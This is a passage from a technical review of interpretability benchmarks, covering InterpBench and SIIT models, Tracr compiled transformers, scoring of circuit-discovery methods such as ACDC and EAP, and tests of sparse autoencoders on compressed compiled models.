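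Gupta and colleagues swapped one component at a time and counted how often the output changed. For numerical outputs, they ignored differences below 0.05. In the 16 main models, swapping a component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs, and usually none. With IIT alone, several components outside the circuit had large effects.

They then removed all the components outside the circuit at once, either replacing each activation with its average or setting it to zero. If the circuit alone computed the output, the accuracy should have stayed high. The table shows five of the programs.

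| Program | Outputs changed by one swap inside the circuit | Outputs changed by one swap outside | Accuracy with averages outside | Accuracy with zeros outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "x" so far | 100% | 0–9% | 0% | 13.1% |
| Balance of brackets | 71–99% | 0% | 52.5% | 24.8% |
| Remove repeated neighbours | 37–100% | 0% | 82.9% | 52.7% |
| Extract unique tokens | 13–100% | 0–4% | 88.9% | 54.4% |
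| Detect spam words | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.5% |

The numerical programs did worst. For the program that computes the share of "x", accuracy was 0% with a tolerance of 0.05 and 84.1% with a tolerance of 0.25. But the correct answers lie between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.25 is large.

Gupta and colleagues argue that replacing many activations at once puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that numerical outputs are more sensitive to this. They also note that the strictness loss allows a component outside the circuit to make a constant contribution, which could explain why setting such components to zero does damage. In the bracket model, half of the components outside the circuit each changed at least 75% of outputs when set to zero individually.

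Constant contributions explain the damage from replacing components with their averages less well, because replacing a constant with its average changes nothing, at least if the average is taken separately for each position. Many small effects may have added up, or the unused components may have been compensating for each other, as Anders and Garriga-Alonso feared. These 16 models come from the original training method, which swapped one unused component at a time. The labels are therefore reliable for the kind of swap used in training, but less reliable for tools that remove many components together.

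### Are the models realistic?

To measure realism, Gupta and colleagues compared compiled, IIT and SIIT models with transformers trained normally on the same tasks. For the task of computing the share of "x", they made a histogram of the weights that each model's first feed-forward layer uses to write to the residual stream. They then used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far each histogram was from that of the normally trained model.

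They also ran ACDC, which automatically removes connections whose loss barely affects the output. They replaced the rejected components' activations with averages and recorded the accuracy at different levels of strictness. A realistic model's accuracy should rise and fall like the ordinary model's as strictness changes. The correlations in the table are averages over five programs.

| Model | Distance from ordinary weights | Correlation with ordinary model's accuracy |
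|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The weights are much closer to ordinary ones than Tracr's, but a histogram ignores each weight's position in the matrix. Shuffling all the weights would destroy the mechanism but leave the histogram unchanged. Rotating a Tracr model would change its histogram without making the mechanism any more natural.

The comparison with ACDC is better evidence, because it depends on how the networks respond to damage. It is also the main evidence about activations, though it is indirect. However, Gupta and colleagues made both measurements on models trained with the same number of components as the compiled ones. The benchmark's own models have extra heads that training has forced to do nothing, which might make them less realistic.

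### Does forcing a circuit make a model unnatural?

Ordinary training doesn't constrain which components a network uses, so a network trained to follow a given circuit may end up with unusual weights. The results offer some support for this concern. IIT models were closer to ordinary ones than SIIT models were on both measures, probably because IIT doesn't restrict the components outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues consider these differences too small to support a strong claim and leave a more careful analysis to future work.

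Their test of GPT-2 small gives a clearer reason for doubt. In the benchmark's model for indirect object identification, swapping a typical circuit component changed 99% of outputs, and swapping a component outside the circuit changed at most 0.1%. In GPT-2 small, swapping a component changed an average of 2.8% of outputs inside the published circuit and 0.9% outside it, and some components outside had larger effects than some inside. (These figures exclude the first feed-forward layer, which affected almost every output but has no clear label.) Gupta and colleagues conclude that the published circuit is a poor ground truth and that researchers need models with known circuits. The results also suggest that large models spread their work over many components, while SIIT produces a much sharper division.

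SIIT models also have very small gradients, possibly because training continued until every swap was correct. Small gradients put gradient-based tools at a disadvantage, though one that averages gradients along a path between two inputs still did well.

Gupta and colleagues answer that the benchmark is useful even if it isn't fully realistic. The models are tiny and each performs one task, so a tool that can't find the circuit in them should not be trusted on a large language model. This argument is similar to Lindner and colleagues' minimum bar, but a tool could fail because of the small gradients and still work on a model with ordinary gradients.

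SIIT also leaves some of Tracr's simplifications in place. Tan and colleagues note that the models still have no layer normalisation. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders, because a model that performs a single small task has too few features for a meaningful result.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to fix this by training several circuits into one network, with different tasks sharing the same feed-forward layer. They hoped this would produce neurons that respond to unrelated things, as neurons in language models often do. They released the models without checking whether they contained such neurons.

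### Later uses of the method

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) provide a separate test of whether SIIT preserves a program. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two use counting to detect duplicates. For each program, they trained 100 networks with SIIT, all at least 96% accurate.

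They then measured how well a linear map could turn one network's activations into another's. The score is 1 if networks with different programs are as similar as networks with the same program, and 0 if networks with the same program are always more similar. Networks with the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

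All the networks solve the same task, so the differences must come from something other than the correct answers. SIIT therefore seems to carry over more of the program than just its outputs. But this experiment compares SIIT models only with each other, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would lead to similar activations.

The method doesn't work for every program. Tan and colleagues applied it to 30 more candidates from *TracrBench* and kept only the eight that passed their check of the trained model's behaviour. Gupta and colleagues had already taken 59 programs from that collection, so the remaining ones may have been harder. If so, the benchmark contains mostly programs that are easy to train into a network, and a tool's average score on it may overstate how well the tool works on more complicated algorithms.

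## Testing circuit-discovery methods on models with known circuits

A circuit-discovery method takes a model and returns a set of edges. An edge connects one component to a later component that can read its output from the residual stream. Because the stream keeps every output, even a small transformer has many more edges than components. In a compiled model, or an InterpBench model trained to follow one, researchers know from the program which edges the computation uses, so they can count a method's mistakes.

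### Scoring a returned circuit

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a program and compile it, or take a model trained to follow it.
2. Derive the true edges from the program. In the two-layer program for reversing a string, one edge runs from the head that computes the length to the first feed-forward layer, and another runs from that layer to the query of the second head.
3. Run the method on the model without using the program.
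4. Count the returned edges that are in the true circuit and those that are not.
5. Repeat with stricter and looser settings of the method, and combine the results into one score.

Suppose a model has 40 edges, 6 of them in the true circuit, and a method returns 8 edges, 5 of them correct. The true-positive rate is the share of true edges that the method found, 5/6 or 0.83. The false-positive rate is the share of the other 34 edges that it wrongly returned, 3/34 or 0.09.

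A looser setting returns more edges and usually raises both the true-positive and false-positive rates. Plotting the first rate against the second gives the ROC curve, and the area under it (AUROC) is the usual score. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking of the edges and about 0.5 for a random one.

The score also depends on how researchers join the points. With straight lines from (0, 0) through the single point above to (1, 1), the area is 0.87. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) joins the points with steps that take the worst possible values between them, which would give 0.76. With such steps, a method that returns few distinct circuits can score below 0.5 even if it does no worse than guessing.

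### What replaces a removed edge

A method tests an edge by replacing the signal on it, commonly with zeros, the signal's average over many inputs, or its value on another input. This last option is called resampling and is the same operation as an interchange intervention.

In the model that computes the share of "x" so far, the first feed-forward layer writes `is_x` and a head averages it. The table shows what happens on "xacx" when the signal from that layer to the head is replaced. The average used as a replacement is calculated as if the four letters were equally common.

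| Replacement | `is_x` | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| zeros | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| average | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| resampling from "axxb" | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 |

Resampling leaves the second and fourth outputs unchanged here by coincidence, so researchers average the effect over many pairs of inputs.

### How the methods choose edges

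ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the main method of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each component it tests the incoming edges one at a time. If G is the full model, H the part that remains and e the edge under test, ACDC removes the edge permanently when

$$D(G, H \setminus e) - D(G, H) < \tau$$

D measures how far the circuit's output is from the full model's. It is the KL divergence between the two predictions for language models and the distance between the two output vectors for compiled models. A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit. Testing edges separately is slow. A run on GPT-2 small took eight minutes when each head counted as one unit, and some of the more detailed runs took hours.

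Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. It gives each component a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its original activation and the replacement. The loss penalises changes in the output and the number of components kept. At the end, the method rounds every number to 0 or 1. Because it selects components rather than edges, researchers count an edge as selected if the components at both ends are selected. An edgewise version learns a number for each edge instead.

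Edge pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues introduced in 2024, also chooses edges by optimisation, learning a mask over them. Neither of the two InterpBench comparisons below included it.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. If m is the signal on an edge, m′ its replacement and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiving component's input, the estimate is

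$$\mathrm{score}(e) = (m' - m)^{\top} g$$

EAP keeps the edges with the highest scores. Its estimate is accurate only if the loss changes roughly linearly between m and m′. EAP-IG, a variant that uses integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two. An older method, HISP (head importance score for pruning), makes nearly the same estimate as EAP, but for whole components.

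### Results on two compiled models

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP on two Tracr models. One computes the share of "x" and has 10 true edges, and the other reverses a list and has 15. They also tested the methods on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand in trained language models: completing Python documentation, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and indirect object identification. The table gives the area under the curve for edges.

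| Task | Replacement | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "x", compiled | resampling | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| | zeros | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Reverse, compiled | resampling | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| | zeros | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |
| Python documentation | resampling | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| | zeros | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |
| Later year | resampling | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
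| | zeros | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
| Indirect object | resampling | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| | zeros | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |

When ACDC replaced activations with zeros, it found both compiled circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. This was an easy test because unused components in a Tracr model already output zeros. Subnetwork probing was also perfect on both models when scored by components instead of edges, so these tests can't show which of the two methods is better.

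With resampling, both methods did badly on the compiled models. Part of the problem is that some components write the same values for every input. To reverse a list, the model computes each position's partner from the position and the length alone. Swapping in the values from another list of the same length therefore has no effect, and the component appears unnecessary even though the model can't work without it. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC missed every component that depended only on position unless they also randomised the position vectors of the second input. They describe using this fix on both compiled models, so it apparently didn't solve the whole problem. It also can't reveal an edge that carries a true constant, such as Tracr's `one` dimension.

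In the language models, by contrast, replacing activations with zeros lowered ACDC's score on all three tasks, probably because trained components rarely output zeros in normal use. A researcher who chose replacement values by testing on compiled models would therefore have picked the worse option for language models.

Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC beat both other methods on the reversing task, but this is true only when activations are replaced with zeros, not when they are replaced by resampling. HISP's scores are almost identical for the two replacements on every task, although its formula depends on the replacement, so the replacement setting may not have taken effect.

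### Results on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on InterpBench's 16 main models. The table shows how ACDC's edge scores compared with the other methods' scores. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
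| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC was clearly better than EAP and than subnetwork probing on components. Gupta and colleagues also call it significantly better than edgewise subnetwork probing, but the effect size of 0.541 is below the threshold for "small" on the scale they use. They name a test for independent samples, but their p-values fit a test that compares two methods model by model. Such a test would explain the result, since ACDC could have been slightly ahead on most models. ACDC and EAP-IG didn't differ significantly, but 16 models may be too few to detect a difference.

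EAP probably did badly because these models have very small gradients, which don't affect ACDC. ACDC usually scored at least as well on the compiled models as on the trained InterpBench versions, so the trained versions are a somewhat harder test.

The choice of replacement also matters. In the model that detects spam words, resampling the circuit's component changed every output, and replacing it with its average changed 22%. Replacing it with zeros changed none, while zeroing one component outside the circuit changed 10%. A method that used zeros would therefore rank the component outside the circuit above the one in it. Since InterpBench training used resampling, a method that uses another replacement is at a disadvantage.

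In 2026, Tan and colleagues used resampling to run the same five methods on 16 models, 15 from InterpBench and one they had trained themselves. EAP-IG had the highest median score, above 0.95, and plain EAP's was only slightly below 0.946. EAP had done much worse in the earlier comparison, but that comparison used a different set of models. Tan and colleagues also used separate models to choose the best way of turning each method's scores into a circuit. EAP's earlier result may therefore reflect the setup as much as the method.

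Tan and colleagues also trained a graph neural network, which passes information along the connections of a graph, on the labelled circuits of 25 models and tested it on the other 16. Its median score was 0.946, which fell to 0.926 when they removed the connections. A method that learns a separate mask for each model without labels came second, with 0.950.

### High scores with many wrong edges

AUROC can be high even when a method returns many wrong edges, because most edges are outside the circuit. In the test set of Tan and colleagues, the median circuit contained 5.7% of the model's edges. At that proportion, a model with 1,000 edges has 57 in the circuit, and a false-positive rate of 5% means 47 wrong edges.

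They therefore also limited each method to as many edges as the true circuit has. The graph network then had a median precision (the share of returned edges that are correct) of 0.534 and found a median of 46% of the true edges. ACDC and EAP did better on both measures, though their AUROC was slightly lower. For a researcher who wants a short list of edges to study, precision at a realistic circuit size is more useful than the area under the whole curve.

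Averages over InterpBench also give a method repeated credit if it happens to do well on a common graph. The benchmark's labels don't distinguish between each head's query, key and value inputs, so the edges to these inputs have to be merged, which leaves many programs with the same graph. Tan and colleagues removed 48 models because their circuits were identical to those of 8 others after this merging.

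### When another circuit is also correct

A program gives one correct circuit for a model, but there may be others. Suppose two heads write the same value and a later layer needs only one of them. Removing either edge alone changes nothing, while removing both breaks the model. Tan and colleagues define the interaction between two edges as

$$I(e_1, e_2) = \delta_{12} - \delta_1 - \delta_2$$

Here δ is the change in the loss after removing one edge or both. If removing either edge alone leaves the loss unchanged but removing both raises it by 1, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. ACDC would remove whichever edge it tests first and then keep the other. EAP may give both a score near zero, because it estimates the effect of each edge separately. If the program uses both heads, ACDC's circuit is missing an edge compared with the labelled circuit, although it still produces the right output.

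Sun and Toneva cite Méloux and colleagues' (2025) more general result that one algorithm can correspond to several circuits, and one circuit to several algorithms. A low score against the program's graph therefore doesn't always mean the returned circuit is a bad explanation.

Researchers can also check this by measuring the circuit's faithfulness. Two common metrics summarize the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the full model's performance, so lower is better.

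Tan and colleagues found that CPR and CMD rank the methods differently than scoring against the known circuits does. Both versions of subnetwork probing did better than the graph network on CPR and CMD. When scored against the true edges, the graph network matched the edgewise version and beat the other. Subnetwork probing optimises behaviour directly, while the graph network learns from labels, so each did best on the kind of measure it was trained for.

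### Where the test programs come from

A benchmark needs many programs, and writing them by hand is slow. Thurnherr and Scheurer created *TracrBench* to find out whether language models could write them. They chose 121 algorithms and asked GPT-4 to write a RASP program for each. Only 49 were correct, so they wrote the other 72 themselves. Most of the programs contain between 3 and 10 RASP operations, and the longest has 43.

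A program had to pass five checks:

1. It runs without errors.
2. It gives the same outputs as an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs.
3. It passes Tracr's own validation.
4. Tracr can compile it.
5. The compiled transformer gives the correct outputs on the same 1,000 inputs.

Thurnherr and Scheurer then used 20 of the finished programs as examples in the prompt and the other 101 as a test. With up to five attempts per program, GPT-4 Turbo solved 57 of the 101, or 56%, compared with 96% when it wrote ordinary Python for the same tasks. Claude 3 Opus solved 46% of the RASP tasks. The successes were mostly easy programs. Weighting each program by its number of RASP operations lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.29 out of 1. These models date from 2024, and Thurnherr and Scheurer expected later ones to do better.

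Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend using the compiled models to test methods but not to develop them, since a method could come to depend on their unusual weights. They also argue that any method that works on trained transformers should work on compiled ones. ACDC's results contradict this. With resampling, it scored 0.869 on the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small but 0.200 on the compiled reversing model. Researchers should therefore explain why a method fails on a compiled model before rejecting the method.

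### Do the rankings hold for language models?

Methods' rankings on InterpBench only partly match their rankings in other tests. EAP-IG does well on InterpBench, and *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which tests a new method on language-model tasks, also treats it as one of the leading gradient-based methods. Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced EAP in 2023 in "Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery". They found that EAP outperformed ACDC when judged against circuits that people had found by hand, but Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC outperformed EAP on InterpBench. Gupta and colleagues also found that ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, where Conmy and colleagues had found mixed results.

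These comparisons changed the models, the replacements and the answer keys at the same time, so they don't show which change caused the disagreement. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models with known circuits.

The reference circuits for language models are also uncertain. Conmy and colleagues used a 1,041-edge version of the hand-found circuit for indirect object identification, and they warn that such circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. At a low threshold, ACDC returned several heads in GPT-2 small that the original researchers had not listed. The ROC score counts these heads' edges as errors, though some of the heads may take part in the task.

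Conmy and colleagues ran a test that doesn't require a known circuit, in which they scrambled a trained model's weights and ran the methods again. All the methods matched the trained model's behaviour much better than the scrambled model's, which suggests that they detect real structure. But HISP and subnetwork probing with zeros also found subgraphs that fitted the scrambled model fairly well, so these methods may be more likely to report circuits that don't exist.

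## Compressing a compiled model and testing dictionary methods on it

Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream. Its compiled models therefore contain no superposition, which makes them a poor test for sparse autoencoders. Lindner and colleagues devised a compression procedure that forces a compiled model's variables into a narrower stream. Researchers still know which direction represents each variable, as long as the compressed model still carries out the program's steps.

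### How the compression works

The procedure uses a single matrix W with D rows and d columns. D is the width of the compiled model's residual stream, and d is the smaller width that the user wants. The model multiplies everything a component writes by W, and everything a component reads by the transpose of W. A component that would have received the vector v now receives

$$\hat{v} = v\,W W^{\top}$$

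The D-by-D matrix WWᵀ therefore shows what happens to each variable. (The paper calls it WᵀW, which doesn't fit its definition of W.) If a variable's row has a 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the variable survives intact. If the row is close to zero, the compression has dropped the variable. Non-zero entries off the diagonal mean that two variables overlap, so a component that reads one also picks up part of the other.

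All other weights stay frozen, and gradient descent adjusts only W. For an input x, let f(x) be the compiled model's output and h_i(x) the output of its layer i, and let a hat mark the same quantities in the compressed model. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \big\lVert h_i(x) - \hat{h}_{W,i}(x)\big\rVert^2\right]$$

The first term compares the two models' outputs, using cross-entropy for symbols and squared error for numbers. The second compares their layers one by one, to keep the compressed model from producing the same outputs by a different method. Lindner and colleagues gave both terms equal weight and found that other weightings made little difference. They trained each W for 300,000 steps, which took one to four hours on two processor cores.

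Giving each layer its own projection, or training the other weights too, might have produced more realistic models, but it would also have made it easier for the trained models to depart from the program.

### The fraction-of-x model keeps what it needs

The 14-dimensional model that computes the share of "x" tokens worked about as well with six dimensions, but its error rose below that. Lindner and colleagues examined WWᵀ for a version with eight dimensions:

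| Variables | After compression to 8 dimensions |
|---|---|
| `tokens:x`, `is_x`, `frac_prevs` | mostly separate dimensions, though `tokens:x` and `is_x` overlap in part |
| `tokens:a`, `tokens:b`, `tokens:c` | dropped |
| `indices:0` to `indices:4` | kept in overlapping directions |

The program only needs to know whether a letter is "x", so compression can drop the other letters without affecting the result. The position features can overlap because no two are active together. This agrees with earlier toy models of superposition, in which rarely active features shared dimensions. The overlap between `tokens:x` and `is_x` is a newer observation. Both contain the same information once layer 1 has computed `is_x`, and multi-step programs often have such related variables.

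For comparison, Lindner and colleagues also compressed the stream with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. PCA did not separate the useful variables from the useless ones in this way, because variance has little to do with usefulness here. If the four letters are equally common, `tokens:a` has a variance of about 0.19, while the output `frac_prevs` has a variance of about 0.09, averaged over five positions. PCA would therefore tend to favour a letter the program ignores over the program's output.

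### The sorting model changes its code

The program that sorts distinct numbers first computes each number's target position and stores it as a one-hot vector. Its compressed version sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original model stayed around 0.8 (1 would mean they point in the same direction).

Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the target position, which the compressed model seems to store as the size of a single dimension instead of a one-hot vector. (The paper says "compiled" model here, but it must mean the compressed one.) The layer-by-layer term in the loss penalises such a change but does not rule it out.

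This explanation is probably incomplete. For a given output position, a head's score depends linearly on what it reads at each key. If it read only the target number, the highest score would always go to the largest or smallest target, never to one in between. The compressed model must therefore also use other information in the residual stream, perhaps the tokens themselves. Lindner and colleagues based their interpretation on average layer outputs and did not test it with interventions.

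The change makes part of the answer key wrong. The key lists a separate dimension for each target position ("target is 0", "target is 1" and so on), but the model no longer uses that code. If an interpretability tool correctly reported a single direction for the target position, it would be marked wrong. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback for building compression into the compiler, though they also see such departures as a way to learn how networks tend to represent a computation.

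### How a user would notice

Accuracy won't reveal the change in algorithm, since the sorting model was almost always right. Comparing the layers is a better check, but a low cosine similarity is only a sign that the algorithm may have changed. In the fraction-of-x model, deleting `tokens:a`, which the program doesn't use, from the stream at the "a" in "xacx" leaves the algorithm the same. The cosine similarity between the two versions of the stream is still only 0.83, about as low as in the sorting model.

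It helps to break the error down by variable, as Lindner and colleagues did for the target position. The user can also look at the rows of W for all the values of one variable. If these rows lie on one line, the compressed stream can hold only a single number for that variable, however the program labels it. A cautious user would choose the smallest width at which the needed variables still match, which may be larger than the smallest width that gives correct answers.

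An interchange intervention can test whether layer 1's feed-forward part still carries the target positions, even though their encoding has changed. The user inserts one list's target positions while the compressed model sorts another list, and checks whether the output changes as the program predicts. If it does, the model would still be usable for testing circuit discovery, which requires knowing only what each component does. But it would not be a fair test of a dictionary method, because the correct directions would be unknown. InterpBench's models have the same limitation, because their labels name only components.

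### Scoring an autoencoder or a probe

In a compressed Tracr model, the direction of variable i is row i of the compression matrix W. To test a sparse autoencoder, a researcher records the compressed residual stream's activations on many inputs, trains the autoencoder on these activations without using the program, and compares the learned directions with the rows of W.

A common measure for this comparison is the mean-max cosine similarity. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use it to compare autoencoders with the known neurons of a trained language model, and it would work in the same way here. For N true directions u_i and a set R of learned directions r_j,

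$$\mathrm{MMCS}(U,R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

To calculate the score, the researcher finds the closest learned direction for each true one and averages the similarities. The score does not penalise extra learned directions, so the researcher should also calculate it the other way round, finding the closest true direction for each learned one. A unit whose direction matches a true one should also be active on the inputs where the program gives the variable the corresponding value.

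Some variables need special treatment before scoring:

- **Dropped variables.** The compressed stream contains no usable trace of `tokens:a`, so an autoencoder can't be blamed for missing it.
- **Identical variables.** After layer 1, `tokens:x` and `is_x` always have the same value. Only the sum of their directions ever appears in the stream, and no method could separate them from activations alone.
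- **Constants.** The dimension `one` never changes, so an autoencoder may absorb it into a bias instead of giving it a unit.

Lindner and colleagues also proposed using compiled models to test linear probes. A probe for `is_x` could be perfectly accurate on the embeddings, before any layer has computed `is_x`, because it can read `tokens:x` instead. Someone who concluded that the model computes `is_x` there would be wrong, as they could confirm from the program. A compressed model also offers a negative control, because a probe on the embeddings should be unable to tell the letters "a" and "b" apart if W has truly dropped them.

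### Three features in two dimensions

Take the program that sorts three distinct numbers. A target position is 0, 1 or 2, and Tracr gives each value its own dimension. Suppose the compression keeps these values separate but places them in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad WW^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

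When the target is 0, a component reads 1, −½, −½ instead of 1, 0, 0. The interference is negative, so a ReLU would remove it. Three features fit into two dimensions without loss because only one is active at a time.

A sparse autoencoder receives three points in the plane, each at distance 1 from the origin. Its loss penalises the total activity of its units. If the learned directions have length 1, reconstructing one of these points takes a total activity of at least 1, and exactly 1 only if a single unit is active and its direction points straight at the point. The best solution is therefore to learn the three true directions.

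The table gives both versions of the score for this solution and for three faulty ones.

| Learned directions | Average over true directions | Average over learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| the three true ones | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| the true ones for 0 and 1 only | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| the three true ones and (½, √3/2) | 1.00 | 0.88 |

In the second row, two of the three directions are wrong by 30 degrees, but the score is still 0.91. In two dimensions, a direction can't easily be far from all the others. Three random directions would score 0.61 on average over the true directions, and ten would score 0.93. Researchers should therefore compare any result with the score of a random dictionary of the same size. The problem is smaller in wider streams, where random directions are usually further apart.

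The extra direction in the last row can arise when features are active together. Suppose the three features are separate true-or-false variables. When the first two are both true, the stream contains the sum of their directions, (½, √3/2), which also has length 1. Reconstructing this sum from the two original directions takes a total activity of 2, but a new direction for the combination takes only 1. An autoencoder with a spare unit can therefore lower its penalty by adding a feature that isn't in the program. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports this error in trained toy networks.

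The compression could also have put the three targets on one line, at 0, 1 and 2 times the same direction, as it seems to have done in the sorting model. An autoencoder might then learn one unit whose activity rises from 0 to 2. This unit would describe the model well, but it would look like a failure when compared with a list of three separate features.

### Published tests on compiled models

Few researchers have published tests of dictionary methods on compressed compiled models. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on compressed Tracr models, but they counted features and did not match them to the program's variables. No published study seems to have done that matching.

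They compiled programs for reversing and sorting sequences, using five possible tokens and inputs of up to five tokens. They compressed the models much as Lindner and colleagues had, but added a ReLU after the projection to remove small interference. They then trained an autoencoder with 100 units on the final-layer activations of each compressed model that still gave perfect answers.

Their count gives less weight to units that are rarely or weakly active. If p_i is unit i's share of the total activity over all inputs, the effective number of features F and the amount of superposition ψ in a stream with N dimensions are

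$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

If the three targets in the example are equally common, each of the three units has a third of the activity, so F is 3 and ψ is 1.5. A ψ above 1 means the stream holds more effective features than dimensions.

The reversing model started with 45 dimensions and a ψ of about 0.3. As Bereska and colleagues compressed it, ψ rose to 1 but not beyond. With further compression, the numbers of features and dimensions fell together, and eventually the model stopped working. The feature counts settled at 12 for reversing and 10 for sorting. Bereska and colleagues also trained transformers with the same architecture from scratch, and these settled at the same counts, which suggests that the counts depend more on the task than on Tracr's layout. Part of the drop from 45 is unsurprising, since Tracr reserves dimensions for values that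 never occur.

Bereska and colleagues think superposition did not appear because it needs features that are usually inactive, while sequence operations use their features on every input. This explanation only partly fits Tracr's variables. Each value of a five-value variable is inactive most of the time, and Lindner and colleagues found overlapping position features in the fraction-of-x model. But every categorical variable has one active value at each ordinary position, so different variables would constantly interfere if they shared dimensions. Smaller working models may also exist that the training didn't find.

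The study gives little evidence about whether the autoencoders found the right features, since a count of 12 features could come from an autoencoder with all 12 directions wrong. Bereska and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory and advise readers to compare counts between models rather than take them literally, though they think the absolute numbers may be meaningful in a setting this constrained.

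O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, used autoencoders for circuit discovery instead. They trained an autoencoder on the outputs of attention heads and recorded its most active unit for each head and input. In language models, they used some inputs that require the circuit and some that don't, and picked the heads whose most active units appeared only on inputs that require it. For four Tracr programs, they had only inputs that require the circuit, and they scored the query, key and value parts of heads. The area under the ROC curve was 1.0 for all four programs. This score measures how well the method identifies the components that matter, not whether the autoencoder's features correspond to variables. The test was probably also easy, since a Tracr model's idle components output only zeros.

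Gupta and colleagues did not test autoencoders on InterpBench because they thought each model had too few features. The same objection applies to a single compressed Tracr model, which has a dozen features, far fewer than the thousands or millions that researchers look for in a language model.

### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts, only a few of which matter on any given input. Compiled models would be good test cases for it, because the program shows which weights implement which operation. A researcher could rotate the fraction-of-x model to hide the named axes and check whether the method still finds separate parts for the `is_x` lookup and the averaging head.

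The published tests seem to use other models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reports that its method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models with only small errors. Christensen and Smith (2025) extended that method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model with an induction head, which continues a repeated pattern by finding its earlier occurrence.

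For larger models, researchers have to rely on checking whether a method gives consistent results. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) decomposes a four-block language model on two prompts, one about the Python library numpy and one about pandas, first separately and then together. Of the 77 parts in the joint decomposition, 69 strongly matched a part in at least one of the separate decompositions. But a method can make the same mistake every time, so researchers would need a compiled model to check whether the matching parts are also correct.

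## Checking whether a trained transformer runs a given program

A trained transformer that reverses strings correctly may or may not use the two-layer RASP program for reversing. Researchers can treat the program as a hypothesis about how the transformer works and test its implications. The table lists five tests, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Prediction for the reversing program |
|---|---|
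| Train a model of the program's size | two layers with one head each are enough |
| Train a smaller model | one layer is not enough |
| Compare attention patterns | the first head attends equally to all positions, the second to the mirror-image position |
| Swap activations between inputs | inserting the length of a longer string makes positions copy the wrong letters |
| Replace a part with code | a table of lengths can stand in for the first head |

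A program gives only an upper limit on the size a task needs, so the second prediction also assumes that no smaller program exists.

### Models of the predicted size and smaller ones

Weiss and colleagues ran the first three tests on eight tasks. Five are reversing, sorting, the double histogram, and the histogram with and without a BOS token. The sixth, "most frequent", lists the distinct tokens from most to least common, so "abbccddd" becomes "dbca" followed by padding. The last two check whether brackets are properly nested, with one type of bracket or two. At each position, the model has to classify the string so far as balanced, still able to become balanced, or already broken.

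For each task and size, they trained four transformers on 50,000 strings of up to 100 tokens and tested them on 1,000 others. The alphabet had 100 tokens for reversing and sorting and 26 for the counting tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct output tokens. The last four columns are averages over the trained models, and the number of heads is per layer.

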